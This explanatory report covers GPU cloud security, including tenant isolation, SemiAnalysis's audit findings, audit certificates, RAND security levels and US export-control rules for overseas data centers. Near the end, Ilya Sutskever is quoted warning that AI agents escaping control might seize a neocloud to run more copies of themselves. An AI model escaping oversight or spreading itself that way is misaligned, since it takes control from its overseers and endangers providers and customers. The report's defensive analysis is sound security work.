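When a bare-metal tenant leaves, the provider usually reinstalls the server's operating system. That replaces the software on the disk but not the firmware in the server's other parts, which the tenant may have been able to change.

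Nanos and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's BlueField, a network card with its own processor and operating system that can enforce isolation between tenants. By default, the card accepts commands from the server's administrator. On bare-metal servers, the administrator is often the tenant, who could then change the software meant to contain them, and the change would remain in place for the next customer.

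The audit checked for this problem on servers at only a handful of providers and found at least one server where a tenant could reach the card. Nanos and colleagues tested whether the card could be reached and did not report finding one that a tenant had altered. Nvidia's remedy is a "zero-trust" mode that blocks access from the server, but the provider has to switch it on.

Malware can also hide in a GPU. *A Survey of Cloud-Based GPU Threats*, a Trend Micro review by Huq, Lin and colleagues, rates this as unlikely but potentially very damaging, because such malware can evade ordinary security tools and persist. The same seems true of firmware attacks in general. They require more skill than a container escape, so a small neocloud might reasonably fix its containers first.

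### Virtual machines around containers

A customer who escapes from a container inside a virtual machine controls only that virtual machine. Nanos and colleagues used the 2025 container flaw at several providers to become administrators of the virtual machine around the container. They stopped there, so the test did not show how well the virtual machine's isolation would have held. But if the virtual machine belonged to only one customer, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to reach anyone else.

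A virtual machine can also limit the damage from a hijacked GPU if the hypervisor uses the IOMMU to confine the GPU to one customer's share of the host's memory. An attacker who took over the operating system that controls the GPU would then still be inside their own virtual machine.

Virtual machines usually add modest overhead, because a hypervisor can give a virtual machine direct use of a GPU. But each virtual machine needs its own operating system, so it uses more memory and starts more slowly than a container. The overhead matters most for services that start thousands of short jobs.

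Hypervisors have flaws too. Nanos and colleagues report escapes from virtual machines, and they consider virtual machines on a shared server safer than containers but still risky. Providers that want something lighter than a virtual machine sometimes use gVisor, Google's software for isolating containers. It provides stronger isolation than an ordinary container, but Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 affected it too, so it is not a full substitute for a virtual machine.

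### Dedicated hosts and partitioned GPUs

A provider can avoid many of these problems by giving each customer a whole server. A container escape, leftover data or a flipped bit then exposes only the customer's own work. Large AI developers rent whole servers anyway, so they would pay nothing extra. But a student who needs one GPU would have to rent eight, which at $2 per GPU-hour would raise the price from $2 to $16 an hour.

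For small customers, requiring a dedicated GPU inside a virtual machine is probably more reasonable. This follows GPUThor's advice and still lets eight customers share a server.

A dedicated host does not protect the customer from attacks over the network or from firmware that the previous tenant altered. It also gives little protection against malicious software that the customer installs by mistake.

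Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one chip in hardware into as many as seven parts, each with its own processing cores and share of memory. This separates customers more strongly than time-slicing, in which they take turns on the whole chip. MIG also lets a provider sell small amounts of computing power without leaving most of a GPU idle. However, the parts come in fixed sizes, so a busy customer cannot use a neighbor's spare capacity, and many cheaper GPUs do not support MIG.

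MIG's partitions still share some circuits. GPUThor (Lin et al.) cites a 2023 study that challenged MIG's isolation by examining the caches a GPU uses to translate memory addresses. GPUBreach did not test MIG, because providers use it mainly on server GPUs with HBM, on which nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer. MIG's protection against bit flips is therefore mostly untested. MIG seems adequate for separating teams within one company, but unrelated customers should each have a virtual machine as well.

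### Separate management and cluster networks

Each server's baseboard management controller can switch the server off or reinstall its software. If tenants can reach these controllers over the network, a malicious tenant may be able to attack many servers at once. A provider can prevent this by putting the controllers on a separate management network and, as CoreWeave does, blocking access to them from each tenant's operating system. Providers should protect the management ports of network cards and the logins of switches in the same way.

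The main drawback is that customers can no longer restart or repair a server through its controller, so the provider has to offer those functions through a control panel that verifies their identity. A separate network also does not help if an intruder steals the provider's credentials. On one cluster, Nanos and colleagues found that a single provider key gave administrative access to every server. Separate, short-lived keys for each server would have been safer.

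The backend network between GPUs also needs to be divided between customers. Many AI clusters use InfiniBand networks, in which the provider assigns partition keys that determine which machines can communicate. Other keys prevent a machine from changing the network's settings. On Ethernet, virtual networks provide similar separation.

Partitioning need not slow a training run much, but it is easy to get wrong. Nanos and colleagues rented four servers that the provider had correctly placed in a private partition but had also left in the default partition, which contained every machine on the network. As a result, they could find 80 machines, but their own four servers could not complete a basic connection test with each other. An inspector can detect this mistake by renting a few servers and listing the machines visible from them.

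Partitions stop a customer from reaching other customers' machines, but they do not protect a customer's own servers from each other. If a customer has 1,000 servers in one partition, an intruder who breaks into one could compromise all of them, unless the customer divides the cluster further.

### Wiping and checking between tenants

A thorough wipe prevents a server from passing on one tenant's data or malware to the next. Reinstalling the operating system is only one part of it. A provider could work in this order:

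1. Disconnect the server from customer networks.
2. Clear the GPU memory and the local disks.
3. Rewrite the firmware of the controller, the network card and any other part that the tenant could have changed, using trusted copies.
4. Compare the firmware with the approved versions.
5. Install a fresh operating system and issue new keys.

Huq and colleagues recommend clearing GPU memory promptly after each task, and Nanos and colleagues recommend reinstalling the network card's software between tenants.

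Resetting a server between customers costs the provider a larger share of its revenue when rentals are short. Suppose clearing the memory and disks and rewriting the firmware takes an hour on a server with eight GPUs that rent for $2 an hour each. The provider loses $16 in revenue, which is about 0.14% of the $11,520 a customer pays for 30 days, but all of what a customer pays for one hour. Companies that rent by the hour therefore have a strong reason to use virtual machines that keep tenants away from the firmware, so that they can clear memory and disks after every customer but rewrite the firmware much less often.

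Wiping a server between tenants does not stop an attack during a tenancy. It can also fail if altered firmware reports a successful update but keeps the malicious version. The provider should therefore install and check firmware through a path that the previous tenant could not control.

### Attestation

Attestation can provide better evidence that a server is clean. Typically, the chip contains a secret key installed at the factory. As the machine starts, it calculates a digital fingerprint of each piece of firmware and software before running it. The customer or provider sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprints. The checker verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing a report made when the machine was clean.

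Attestation, which checks firmware fingerprints against an approved list, would expose many firmware changes left by a previous tenant, but only if the altered part is measured. A network card that isn't covered could still be compromised. The check adds little to the time a job takes, but every legitimate update changes the fingerprints, so somebody has to maintain the list. If the list is out of date, the check may reject healthy servers and leave expensive chips idle.

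Attestation shows which software is running, but that software may have flaws. A server with an approved but vulnerable version of the Container Toolkit could pass the check and still be compromised by a malicious container. A Rowhammer attack changes memory while the machine is running, so a report from startup would not reveal it either. Attestation is still attractive to regulators because they could check thousands of servers without relying on the provider to report what software is on them.

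### Confidential computing on GPUs

Most of the defenses above require the customer to trust the provider. Confidential computing reduces how much trust is needed. The server's processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot read. A compatible GPU, such as Nvidia's H100, encrypts data traveling between it and the processor and blocks outside access to its own memory.

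A customer could store an encrypted model on the server and ask for an attestation report. If the report is correct, the customer's key service sends the decryption key directly to the protected virtual machine. A dishonest employee of the provider or an intruder who later takes over the host should find only encrypted data.

Encryption slows transfers between the processor and the GPU, so a job that constantly moves data back and forth will lose more speed than a model that stays in GPU memory, which may lose little. Customers also have to manage keys and may have fewer debugging tools, and the provider loses some of the readings it could use to recognize suspicious work. Given Brackett's doubts about the equipment's availability and cost, requiring encryption universally would be premature, but requiring it for a customer's most valuable models might be reasonable where the hardware already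 supports it.

Confidential computing still leaves a server open to some attacks. Lin and colleagues cite research showing that the connection between processor and GPU can still leak data in this mode. An intruder who controls the host can also switch off the machine. Encryption will not protect the data if a thief steals the customer's login and gets the key service to release the key.

### Stopping one break-in from spreading

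An intruder who takes over one host can search it for stored credentials that work on other systems. Large clusters often run Kubernetes, software that distributes containers among many servers. Wiz warned that an attacker could escape from a container and use the host's secrets to attack the cloud service's control systems. If several tenants share those systems, one escape could give the attacker control of every server and every customer's models.

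To prevent this, the provider can give each tenant its own control software and each server only the credentials it needs. It can also set a rule that rejects any container requesting special access to its host. Hugging Face had no such rule on the cluster where OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights, according to Nanos and colleagues. The rule would not have stopped the first break-in, but it might have kept the agents from going further. Some legitimate monitoring tools need special access, so the provider has to approve exceptions, which can inconvenience customers.

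Nanos and colleagues consider a design bad if a single mistake can immediately expose other tenants' data. This test is useful to regulators because they can apply it without predicting the next flaw. A provider that separates tenants only with containers fails it. Running the containers inside virtual machines, with separate networks and limited credentials, gives a provider a much better chance of confining an intruder to one server.

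Even then, the intruder may find a valuable model on that server. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the intruder could copy a 200-gigabyte model in less than three minutes. Limiting the server's outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second would lengthen the theft to about 44 hours, which would give the provider time to notice. A chatbot could still run normally, because the limit would allow about 300,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each. The limit would be too low for a customer who makes videos or regularly backs up a model to another site, so the provider would need to set it separately for each use.

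## What audits of GPU clouds found

The research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters at 25 providers between April and July 2026, looking for configuration mistakes. A provider that promises to keep its tenants apart can still misconfigure a network or a dashboard, and its customers may never notice. Nanos and colleagues began with basic checks of whether software was up to date, then moved on to full security audits, which they gave the providers for free.

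### How SemiAnalysis tested providers

The testers had the same access as a paying customer. They could compare software with the minimum safe versions, list the machines visible on a cluster's networks, start containers that test for known flaws, and see what a monitoring dashboard showed. They looked only for publicly known flaws and configuration mistakes.

SemiAnalysis relied on interviews to assess what customers cannot see, such as firmware management and storage design. Interviews are weaker evidence than tests because an engineer can describe a sound design without knowing that one cluster does not follow it.

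The 25 clouds tested are about 8% of the 323 GPU clouds that Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) count in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, but they probably hold a much larger share of the chips, because most of the others seem to be very small. In *ClusterMAX 2.0*, Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) rated 84 of the 209 providers they then knew of and estimated that those 84 made up 95% of the market by volume, leaving 5% for the other 125.

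Nanos and colleagues do not report how many of the 25 passed. The overall ratings that SemiAnalysis published in September 2026 combine security with speed, reliability, support and price, so they do not give this number either. Of 77 providers, 19 earned a medal (platinum, gold, silver or bronze) and 15 received a "Participation Ribbon" for doing the bare minimum. Microsoft's Azure, which had a gold rating at the time of the audit, passed four version checks that an unnamed bronze provider failed, but Azure's own Nvidia driver was older than the minimum safe version.

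### Failures that recurred

Outdated software was a common problem. Only a few of the neoclouds tested had an automated system for following security bulletins, and most of the others patched monthly or less often. Brackett cites a Google Cloud report finding that attackers began exploiting flaws an average of five days after disclosure, down from 32 days a year earlier. If flaws appear at random times and a provider patches every 30 days, about 83% of the flaws will stay unpatched for more than five days.

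The audit also found poorly separated networks. On another cluster, testers could see 532 names and endpoints, some of which identified other customers. The cause was a default partition left active, as it was on the cluster where they could see 80 machines.

In the most serious case, a provider used vCluster, an open-source tool for dividing a Kubernetes cluster among tenants, but let the tenants share servers and control software, contrary to the tool's documentation. The software on the cluster was more than two years out of date. The provider had not properly blocked traffic between tenants, and anyone on the internet could reach the program that manages containers on each server. These mistakes opened three possible routes into other tenants' systems, and the testers built a working attack for one of them in an afternoon.

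One tenant on that cluster sold the public access to AI models. An attacker could have read its users' prompts and perhaps altered the replies. If a programmer's AI agent ran commands from those replies without asking, the attacker could also have taken over the programmer's computer. Criminals have started to attack such companies. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier et al., 2026) lists a November breach at the model-hosting company Fireworks that affected Cursor, Notion and Uber.

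### Providers' replies and the limits of the audit

SemiAnalysis gave each provider 90 days to fix what it found. In every case the provider confirmed a fix in writing or SemiAnalysis verified one before the deadline, although the provider with the vCluster problem needed reminders over a few months. When providers were slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis told their customers and investors, but an ordinary customer would have much less influence.

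Two providers' replies are on record. One said that a network key was missing because it had rushed to deliver the test cluster before finishing its normal setup. After a 2025 test, SemiAnalysis published a sentence about the other provider's exposed endpoints. That provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword it, saying that the wording could harm the brand and that engineers had since fixed the problem. SemiAnalysis kept the finding but corrected the test date.

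The missing key points to a weakness in the method. The providers supplied the clusters and knew who would test them, so a test cluster may be less secure than the ones customers normally get if it was set up in a hurry, or more secure if it was prepared carefully. SemiAnalysis also sells research about the industry it rates, and it withholds the names of the providers with the worst failures, so outsiders cannot check those findings.

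The audit is good evidence that serious and easily avoidable failures exist at several providers, including some that serve banks and AI laboratories, but it does not reliably show how common these failures are.

### What the common certificates cover

Most cloud customers never run such tests and rely on certificates instead. In a SOC 2 report, the provider describes its security controls, and an independent accounting firm tests them against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the controls' design on a single date, while a Type II report covers how they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

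ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Its auditors check that a company identifies its risks, chooses controls to address them and reviews the results. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes more specific lists of controls for cloud computing and AI. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) explain how to audit a cloud that hosts AI systems.

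FedRAMP is the US government's program for certifying cloud services that federal agencies use. It draws on SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalog leaves many details to each organization, such as how quickly it must install security updates. The *Rev5 Control Guidance* refers providers to FedRAMP's own rules on such matters.

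### Following one failure through each scheme

One provider in the audit gave its tenants a dashboard to monitor their machines. The dashboard SemiAnalysis received as a tenant at first also showed another customer's server. After reporting this, the testers found that the dashboard fetched its data with a key that could read every tenant's records, and only the display hid other tenants' data. With the key, the testers could see how busy other customers' GPUs were, the names of their projects and how many requests their AI models were serving. The customers included banks, telephone companies and a national intelligence agency.

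A SOC 2 auditor would probably check how the provider grants and removes access to its monitoring system, perhaps by sampling employees' accounts. The key belonged to a program, so the sample could easily omit it. The auditor would be more likely to find the problem if the provider had listed the separation of customers' monitoring data as one of its controls. An ISO 27001 audit would also depend on whether the provider had recognized the risk, so a provider that had overlooked it could pass either audit.

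The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines come much closer. Under them, auditors should confirm that only authorized staff can read infrastructure logs and that access controls keep customers' data separate. Each time someone reads a log, the provider should record who did so and which customer's data they saw. An auditor who examined those records carefully might notice that one key was being used to read every customer's data. But auditors mostly review documents and interview staff, so they could accept a written policy that the dashboard did not follow.

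FedRAMP would offer a better chance of finding the badly configured key. Its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) defines vulnerabilities broadly enough to include such a key, and its detection methods include penetration tests, in which experts attack a system with the owner's permission. FedRAMP's 2022 guidance for these experts included attacks by one tenant on another and on the provider's management systems, so a tester who followed it would have had good reason to try the key.

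| Type of audit | Main evidence | Would it have found the dashboard key? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Samples showing that the company's stated controls worked | Probably not, unless the company listed this control |
| ISO 27001 | Risk assessments, chosen controls and internal reviews | Probably not, unless the company had recognized the risk |
| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Documents, interviews and records of who read which logs | Possibly |
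| FedRAMP | Repeated automated checks, independent assessment and penetration tests | Probably, if the tester attacked from a tenant's account |
| SemiAnalysis | Direct tests from a tenant's account | Yes |

FedRAMP's regular scans should find an outdated version of Nvidia's Container Toolkit, because a scanner can recognize a known flaw from the version number. A SOC 2 auditor might only confirm that the provider follows its own patching policy, and a policy of monthly patching can leave a dangerous flaw open for weeks.

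FedRAMP also recommends deadlines based on how severe a flaw is, whether attackers are likely to be able to exploit it, and whether they can reach it from the internet. For the worst flaws, providers in the strictest class should reduce the danger within 12 hours of evaluating them, and those in the lightest class within four days. The deadline for the least urgent flaws is 192 days. These rules become mandatory on December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027, but the deadlines are worded as "should" rather than "must". Providers rate their own flaws, and FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) warns that reckless or deliberate errors in these ratings will count against a provider's certification.

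SemiAnalysis does not name the providers with the worst failures, so outsiders cannot tell which certificates they held. Azure has long had SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and FedRAMP authorizations, but still ran an outdated driver. That is a much smaller fault than the dashboard key, but it shows that a certificate does not guarantee current software on every cluster.

### Which attackers a provider can stop

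None of these certificates states which attackers a provider could withstand. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, attempts to do so by defining five levels of security for a model's weights, the learned parameters that let anyone who copies them run the model. Each level should stop most attacks from a more capable group than the level below it.

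| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One skilled person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
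| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's security levels do not correspond exactly to certificates, because RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop, while auditors check controls. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 seem most useful at levels 1 and 2, where basic access control and patching stop many attacks. FedRAMP's stricter classes require more, but even a provider that meets every requirement may not reach level 4. Nevo and colleagues thought that protection against the most capable states would take years of further investment.

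Some providers in the audit would apparently have failed at RAND's level 1. The attack on the badly configured vCluster system took an afternoon, and an eight-GPU server costs $384 a day at $2 per GPU-hour. An amateur attacker could manage both the time and the expense. Such attacks have also become easier since RAND defined its levels, because attackers can now get help from freely downloadable AI models, as Nanos and colleagues did when writing some of their test attacks.

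After SemiAnalysis published its audit, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now runs another AI company, warned that AI agents that escape control might next try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. He urged neoclouds to greatly improve their security and companies whose AI models are good at hacking to help them.

### What outsiders can learn

Brackett's brief for the Atlantic Council is mainly about how governments decide which clouds to trust. They often judge a provider by its nationality or the location of its servers, because these are easy to check. Brackett considers location a poor proxy for security, since a container flaw works the same way in every country. Rules based on nationality also encourage companies to use intermediaries and complicated legal structures.

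Brackett gives an example from the US Defense Department, which restricted who could work on its cloud systems. Microsoft used "digital escorts", people with security clearances who supervised engineers elsewhere, including some in China. The escorts often lacked the expertise to judge what the engineers were doing, but an inspector who checked only their clearances would have found nothing wrong. ProPublica revealed the arrangement in 2025 and reports that Microsoft has since stopped using China-based engineers for this work.

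Customers can learn more from certificates, but even these are often hard to examine. Fluidstack's *Security built for high-stakes AI* displays logos for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and mentions a penetration test from October 2024. Customers have to request the reports, which is reasonable because a detailed report could help attackers. As a result, most people see only the logos and cannot tell which services the auditor examined or what exceptions the reports contain.

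Outsiders find it even harder to check what a provider does with customers' data. According to Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, many AI providers that promised not to keep customers' prompts kept them anyway. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, removed 125 listings that made this promise. A customer could not have discovered the problem by sending prompts and reading the replies.

Brackett therefore wants governments to demand information that customers cannot get and to require providers to share security indicators even if those providers do not sell to the government. These measures would help most when chips are scarce, because customers can then do little to punish a careless provider. Brackett warns that customers who urgently need computing power may overlook poor security, and Nanos, Harshe and Kruse reported in September that the supply of available GPUs had fallen to zero.

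### Cost and time

Certification takes months. A provider cannot get a SOC 2 Type II report when it opens, because the auditor has to examine a period of normal operation. If preparation takes three months, the examined period lasts three more, and the auditor takes one month to write the report, the process takes seven months. FedRAMP can also delay new services. Brackett cites a US Government Accountability Office report in which federal agencies named slow cloud certification as an obstacle to using generative AI.

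The cost is harder to establish, because auditors usually quote a price for each customer and much of the expense is the provider's own staff time. Much of it is also fixed, which puts small companies at a disadvantage. Suppose audits, penetration tests and the necessary staff cost $200,000 a year, and every GPU earns $2 an hour all year:

| GPUs | Annual revenue | Share spent on certification |
|---|---|---|
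| 64 | $1.1 million | 18% |
| 1,024 | $17.9 million | 1.1% |
| 16,000 | $280 million | 0.07% |

The expense might reasonably lead the smallest provider to give up, though the largest would barely notice it. A regulator could reduce the burden by accepting existing reports. FedRAMP already lets providers use results from any independent assessor it recognizes, which can spare them paying for the same tests twice.

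Direct tests can be much cheaper than certification. SemiAnalysis's version check takes a few minutes, and its full set of performance and reliability tests needs four servers for a few days. Four eight-GPU servers would cost $4,608 for three days at $2 per GPU-hour, plus the testers' time. These tests would miss poor hiring practices or an unlocked data center door, which certificates cover. A small provider could start with an outside test of its tenant isolation and get a full certificate once it has grown.

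### Practices that are already normal

Competent providers already have SOC 2 or ISO 27001. SemiAnalysis calls these credentials basic and may rate a provider as "Underperforming" for lacking them. vCluster's *ClusterMAX Criteria Guide* lists what else SemiAnalysis looks for, including penetration tests, separate customer networks, correctly set InfiniBand keys and a current Container Toolkit. SemiAnalysis says its criteria reflect what customers expect.

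Nvidia sets similar requirements for AI clouds. It requires providers to separate tenants' computing, networks and storage, to have separate control systems, and to keep security logs for at least 30 days. A regulator that required these practices would be asking providers to follow advice they already have.

Fast patching is less common. The best clouds use the same automated system to install patches and to set up new clusters. Nanos and colleagues recommend joining Nvidia's program that warns providers about flaws before making them public. A regulator that wants patches within days may have to give smaller companies time to build the necessary tools.

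Even fewer neoclouds pay outsiders who report security flaws. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one, Together. The others at best published an address for security reports, which costs almost nothing and would be easy to require of every provider.

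## Security plans required of overseas data centers

In October 2024 BIS created the Data Center Validated End User (VEU) authorization, which let trusted data centers abroad import advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, operators had to show US officials their security plans and customer lists and let them inspect the site. At first BIS listed what applicants had to describe, and three months later it added detailed rules on how secure the sites had to be. The Trump administration stopped enforcing those rules before the main security duties took effect, and it formally rescinded them in November 2026.

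### How the authorization worked

BIS has run a validated end user (VEU) program since 2007 for approved buyers in China and India, including chip manufacturers. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the program to data centers in countries where exports of advanced chips already required a license, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The expansion still excluded countries in Group D:5.

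Either the operator or an exporter acting on its behalf could apply. The operator's national government also had to assure the United States that the operator would use the technology safely and securely.

A committee of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy reviews applications, and other agencies may join. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to approve an application but only a majority to remove a company. If only the four departments vote, one can block an application and three can end an authorization. In 2025 the committee removed three chip manufacturers in China, including subsidiaries of Samsung and SK hynix (BIS, 2025).

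The committee would consider the applicant's record on export controls, its ties to other companies and its ability to meet the conditions. An operator that failed this review could still apply for ordinary licenses. Because the authorization was optional, BIS could reasonably require more of applicants than it would of every cloud provider.

Approval covered nearly all the controlled equipment a data center needs, but not military items or items controlled for missile-technology or crime-control reasons. The operator could move chips within the country only to its own approved sites and needed further permission to send them to anyone in a third country.

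BIS would grant the status in a letter listing the permitted items and any conditions, which would be tailored to the risk. BIS's examples of conditions included carrying out specified security measures, keeping out people who work for barred organizations, accepting inspections, and promising not to provide computing power above set thresholds to "entities or countries of concern". A letter could therefore restrict remote rentals as well as the movement of chips. But applicants could not know in advance how strict their conditions would be.

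Operators would also report to BIS twice a year. The reports could cover the chips on site, when they arrived and who received them, how the operator used its computing power, and who its customers were.

### What applicants had to describe

BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists the application requirements. Some help an operator or BIS find malicious tenants, others harden the site, and a few do both.

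| Item | Helps find malicious tenants | Hardens the site |
|---|---|---|
| Customer list | Yes | No |
| Plan for how much computing power each use needs | Yes | No |
| Logging and monitoring plan | Yes, if it covers tenants' activity | Yes, by revealing break-ins |
| Standard cloud configuration and identity process for tenants | Partly, by linking activity to an account | Yes |
| Incident plan | Yes, if it covers abuse by tenants | Yes |
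| Cybersecurity plan and network design | Little | Yes |
| Personnel security and access policies | Little | Yes |
| Supply-chain plan | No | Yes |
| On-site reviews by US officials | Yes, if they examine customer records | Yes |

The computing plan is the most unusual item. Suppose an operator says it needs 2,000 accelerators for universities and 8,000 to run chatbots, but its next report shows that one customer used 6,000 of them for two months. At 40% utilization, 6,000 H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, enough for a substantial training run. BIS could then ask about the discrepancy without seeing any of the customer's data. But a customer could finish such a run before the next report was due.

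The customer list would help BIS check customers against its intelligence on front companies, which operators do not have. The supplement asked for "current and potential customers" but not who owned them, so a front company would appear under an innocuous name and BIS would have to find the owner itself.

The identity process for tenants is probably narrower than a KYC check. Identity and access management usually means deciding which accounts may log in and what they may do. It can limit the damage from a stolen password, but it does not verify that a company is what it claims to be.

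On-site reviews are valuable because inspectors can compare the operator's description with the site. They can count chips, read logs and try a tenant's account, as SemiAnalysis did in its audit. But Supplement No. 8 set no minimum for most of these plans. An operator could truthfully describe a policy of patching once a month, and the committee would have to decide whether that was good enough.

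### From descriptions to requirements

BIS supplied many of the missing standards in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for lower-risk cases. It also controlled the unpublished weights of the most powerful AI models. BIS argued that exports increase the risk of theft even when the buyer is trustworthy and the country is an ally with good export controls. By that reasoning, an approved operator needed strong security wherever it built data centers.

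The security duties are in BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, which has 19 numbered paragraphs.

*Cybersecurity.* Data centers had to meet the NIST controls associated with FedRAMP High, plus nine more. An outside assessor had to certify this every year, and only assessors who had already certified a FedRAMP High cloud provider qualified. Certification made compliance easy for BIS to check, but the experience requirement limited the choice of assessors. Operators also had to follow all the best practices in the US National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems. Because guidance is often general, an inspector might struggle to tell whether an operator had followed all of it.

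Operators had to keep controlled model weights on devices that no other organization used. They also had to work out the rate at which each interface to the weights needed to send data, then monitor the flow and cap it at that rate. If someone could copy the weights through an interface within six months at the capped rate, the interface could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API.

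For a 200-gigabyte model, the six-month limit works out as follows:

- Data to copy: 200 × 10⁹ bytes
- Six months: about 15.8 million seconds
- Rate: about 12,700 bytes, or 0.1 megabits, per second

At four bytes per token, that is about 3,200 tokens a second. A popular chatbot produces far more, so it would have needed the narrow API. That requirement seems sensible, because a thief who can only send questions and receive text has a much harder task than one who can copy files.

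*Physical security.* Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed guards on patrol at all hours or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time. It also had to meet parts of the US military's building standard for rooms that hold highly classified information. These rules address spies and thieves, but not a customer who escapes from a software container. An inspector can check most of them in an afternoon.

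Operators also needed procedures to prevent the seizure of chips. The supplement did not say what these procedures should be, and even a company that can protect its building against burglars has little control over its own government.

*Personnel.* Operators had to plan how they would vet everyone with access to the site or its systems, and run a program to detect insider threats. They were to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in Macau or a Group D:5 country. This might exclude a programmer who had done compulsory military service in Russia, a Group D:5 country. People who had worked for companies based in those places needed extra vetting.

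The exclusion for unescorted access is better suited to people who enter the building than to engineers who maintain its systems from another country. Those engineers would at least fall under the general vetting plan. But Microsoft's use of "digital escorts" for engineers in China shows that escorts may achieve little if they cannot understand the work.

Operators had to agree on a shipment plan with the chip supplier, keep a record of who held the chips at each stage, and inspect them on arrival. They had 30 days to report theft, loss or tampering. That seems slow for theft, since a smuggler could move and resell the chips within days. Operators also needed a verifiable procedure for disposing of old chips.

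On February 1 and August 1, operators had to account for the chips at each facility, including those they had lost, damaged, moved or resold. They had to tell BIS if they failed to meet any requirement, keep records for five years and cooperate with audits. BIS could respond to violations by revoking the authorization in one country or worldwide, or by refusing further chips.

### Universal and national authorizations

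The AI Diffusion Rule divided the Data Center VEU into two types.

| | Universal VEU | National VEU |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible companies | Based in the United States or a listed ally | Based anywhere outside Macau and Group D:5 |
| Where they could build | Any country outside Macau and Group D:5 | The country that BIS approved |
| Arrangement with the home government | Not required | Required unless the country was a listed ally |
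| Customer list in the application | Not required | Required, with narrow exceptions |
| Moving chips abroad | 60 days' notice to BIS | Operator had to be able to verify that chips had stayed in the approved country |

A universal VEU had to own its computing capacity, according to the US Census Bureau's notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*. This would have excluded resellers without their own chips. A universal VEU could place at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the listed allies, and at most 7% in any one of those other countries. US companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with a million equal chips could put 70,000 in one such country and would need sites in at least four to use its full 25%. Spreading chips across countries meant securing more sites, but it limited how many chips one government could seize.

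For national VEUs, BIS suggested verifying a chip's location by its ping time, the time it takes to answer a nearby trusted server. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 2 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 400 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometers of the server. That rules out Singapore, about 300 kilometers away. An operator can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

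A cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer a location check on behalf of a chip that had left the country, so the chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, as in attestation. The server timing the reply also has to be close to the chip, because a reply within 10 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 1,000 kilometers, which could be in any of several countries.

### Close attention to owners, less to tenants

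Supplement No. 10 required data center operators to report stakes held by companies based in Macau or Group D:5. Operators whose shares traded mainly in allied countries could leave out stakes below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, but there were no other exceptions. In a company worth $10 billion, $1 million is 0.01% of the shares. A large listed company may not know about every stake that small, since investors can hold shares through banks and funds.

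The supplement set no comparable test for the owners of tenants. It required "ongoing monitoring" and "end user due diligence" but did not specify which documents to check or how much of a tenant a Chinese company could own. It also made operators responsible for ensuring that nobody used the chips for prohibited military purposes or human rights abuses. A provider that cannot see its customers' data would find this hard, and the supplement gave no safe harbor to providers whose customers deceived them.

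The limits on what tenants could do were also fairly narrow. An operator needed permission to train a model above the control threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a customer based outside the listed allies. It could fine-tune such a model without permission if the fine-tuning took no more than 25% of the original training operations. For a model at the threshold, the limit would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 46 days on 16,000 H100s at 40% utilization. The supplement left inference unrestricted unless the United States imposed equivalent limits at home.

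A Chinese company that rented chips for inference or a smaller training run would therefore not necessarily have broken these rules, although other export controls might have applied. The supplement's ban on chip transfers dealt with handing over the hardware. The example condition from October 2024 was potentially stricter in this respect, because it limited computing power regardless of how the customer used it.

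BIS also narrowed its requirement to provide customer lists. In October 2024 it applied to every applicant, but from January 2025 it applied only to national VEUs. BIS may have trusted large US and allied companies to check their own customers. But those companies have the most computing power to rent out, and false identities can fool even the best-known providers, as with Microsoft's 580 fraudulent accounts.

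Supplement No. 10 therefore did much more to harden sites than to detect malicious customers. Its annual certification and weight-protection rules could be a useful basis for a future license, at least for operators that store valuable AI models, but its rules on customers would need more work.

### Non-enforcement and repeal

Most of the AI Diffusion Rule required compliance from May 15, 2025. The paragraphs on baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and personnel did not require compliance until January 15, 2026, presumably to give operators time to prepare.

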